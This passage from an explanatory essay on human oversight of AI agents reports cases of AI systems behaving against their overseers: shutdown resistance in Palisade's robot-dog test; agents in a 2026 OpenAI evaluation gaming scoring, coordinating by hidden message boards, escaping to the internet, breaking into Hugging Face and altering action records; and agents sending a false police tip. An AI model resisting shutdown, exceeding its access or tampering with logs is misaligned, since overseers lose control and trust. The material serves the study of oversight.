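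Palisade later moved the test to a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance on Robots* (2026), a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol and could see a person press its shutdown button. The model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten trials, the true rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the experiment shows the behaviour isn't limited to maths problems on a screen.

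All these tests gave the model access to its own shutdown mechanism, so they don't show that an agent could resist an outside order that cuts its power, ends its process or withdraws its permissions. They support keeping the mechanism out of the agent's reach, whatever the agent's motive for interfering.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents by external means, but for several days it did not know it needed to. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, though they could fetch software from a shared store. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

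The agents began leaving each other messages in the software store, then found a way through it to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

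OpenAI's own technical report gives the sequence of events on both sides:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help in the software store | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert and found the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
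| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store | Found the break-in, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Started a new message board | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after an alert first led its staff to the message board, and about eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The attack ended without this override. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the start of 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

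When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

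The agents wrote openly about cheating and the attack, but no monitor was reading their chains of thought during these tests, so hidden reasoning was not the main problem. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a test on a known case, and the monitor may do less well on the next one.

In June, by contrast, the information reached people. The staff who investigated the alert knew that agents were using the store to communicate, but they didn't see this as a reason to stop the run. The leaders responsible for incidents also didn't see the significance of the messages. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseers had data but not epistemic access, because they did not know enough to recognise the risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that OpenAI missed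 or failed to act on.

Wijk and colleagues also found altered records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The alterations all appeared to be small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with these findings, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues add that they could have missed more skilful changes.

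Even after the incident, investigators struggled to see what had happened. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The computing for this would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices. An overseer who must decide within minutes has far fewer resources.

Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Agents stole more credentials at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48, almost five hours after the alert. OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down all work with the family of models involved, and on 29 July it found one more version still running. Even if a stop order is only a single bit of information, someone has to know everything it should apply to.

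OpenAI has since set itself time limits. Its new system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. These measures address the mistake of June more directly than a better monitor would, because they make doubt or a lack of response a reason to stop.

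*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

### What supervision does to people

OpenAI's new rules still depend on people who can judge an alert quickly. Research on other kinds of automation suggests that people may not do this well for long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

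Reliable automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82 per cent when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. A monitor for AI agents that works steadily for months recreates the constant condition.

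People may also lose the skill they need to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four medical centres in Poland where doctors had started using an AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. When they worked without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

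Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the rare cases that the designers couldn't automate. But people learn to handle rare cases by doing routine work, so those who only oversee can lose the ability that oversight depends on. An engineer who has only approved database jobs for two years may no longer recognise an unsafe deletion, even with every log available.

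Taking over also takes time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. If an error doubles every five seconds, it grows 1.3-fold before the fastest driver takes over and about 35-fold before the slowest does. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave some slower drivers with an error they can't correct.

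These studies covered pilots' tasks, driving and medical examinations, not the supervision of AI agents. The direct evidence on agents is mostly about how often people step in. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

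Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible use of limited attention. On complex tasks, the agent also paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. But the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, so a user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns might catch every serious mistake or none.

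Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. If nearly all the requests were harmless, careful users would also approve nearly all of them. To tell careful users from careless ones, a tester could add requests known to be harmful and count how many users refuse them. Airport security staff test baggage screeners in a similar way, by sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

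### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out requirements for human oversight. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or help to run critical infrastructure. The database agent would usually fall outside it. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

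- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies.
- Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

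Article 14 therefore covers the information needed for an override, the override command, and the need for a stopped system to be safe. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

But Article 14 contains no measurable test of the overseer's information. It doesn't specify what share of anomalies a person must be able to detect, how old a report may be or how many cases one person may supervise. Its only numerical rule is that when a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If both look at the same poor image, the second person adds no new source of information.

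A provider could therefore supply a working stop button and a detailed dashboard without measuring whether an overseer can tell when to press the button. The technical standards that support the Act could require providers to measure this, for instance through trials with planted faults.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.
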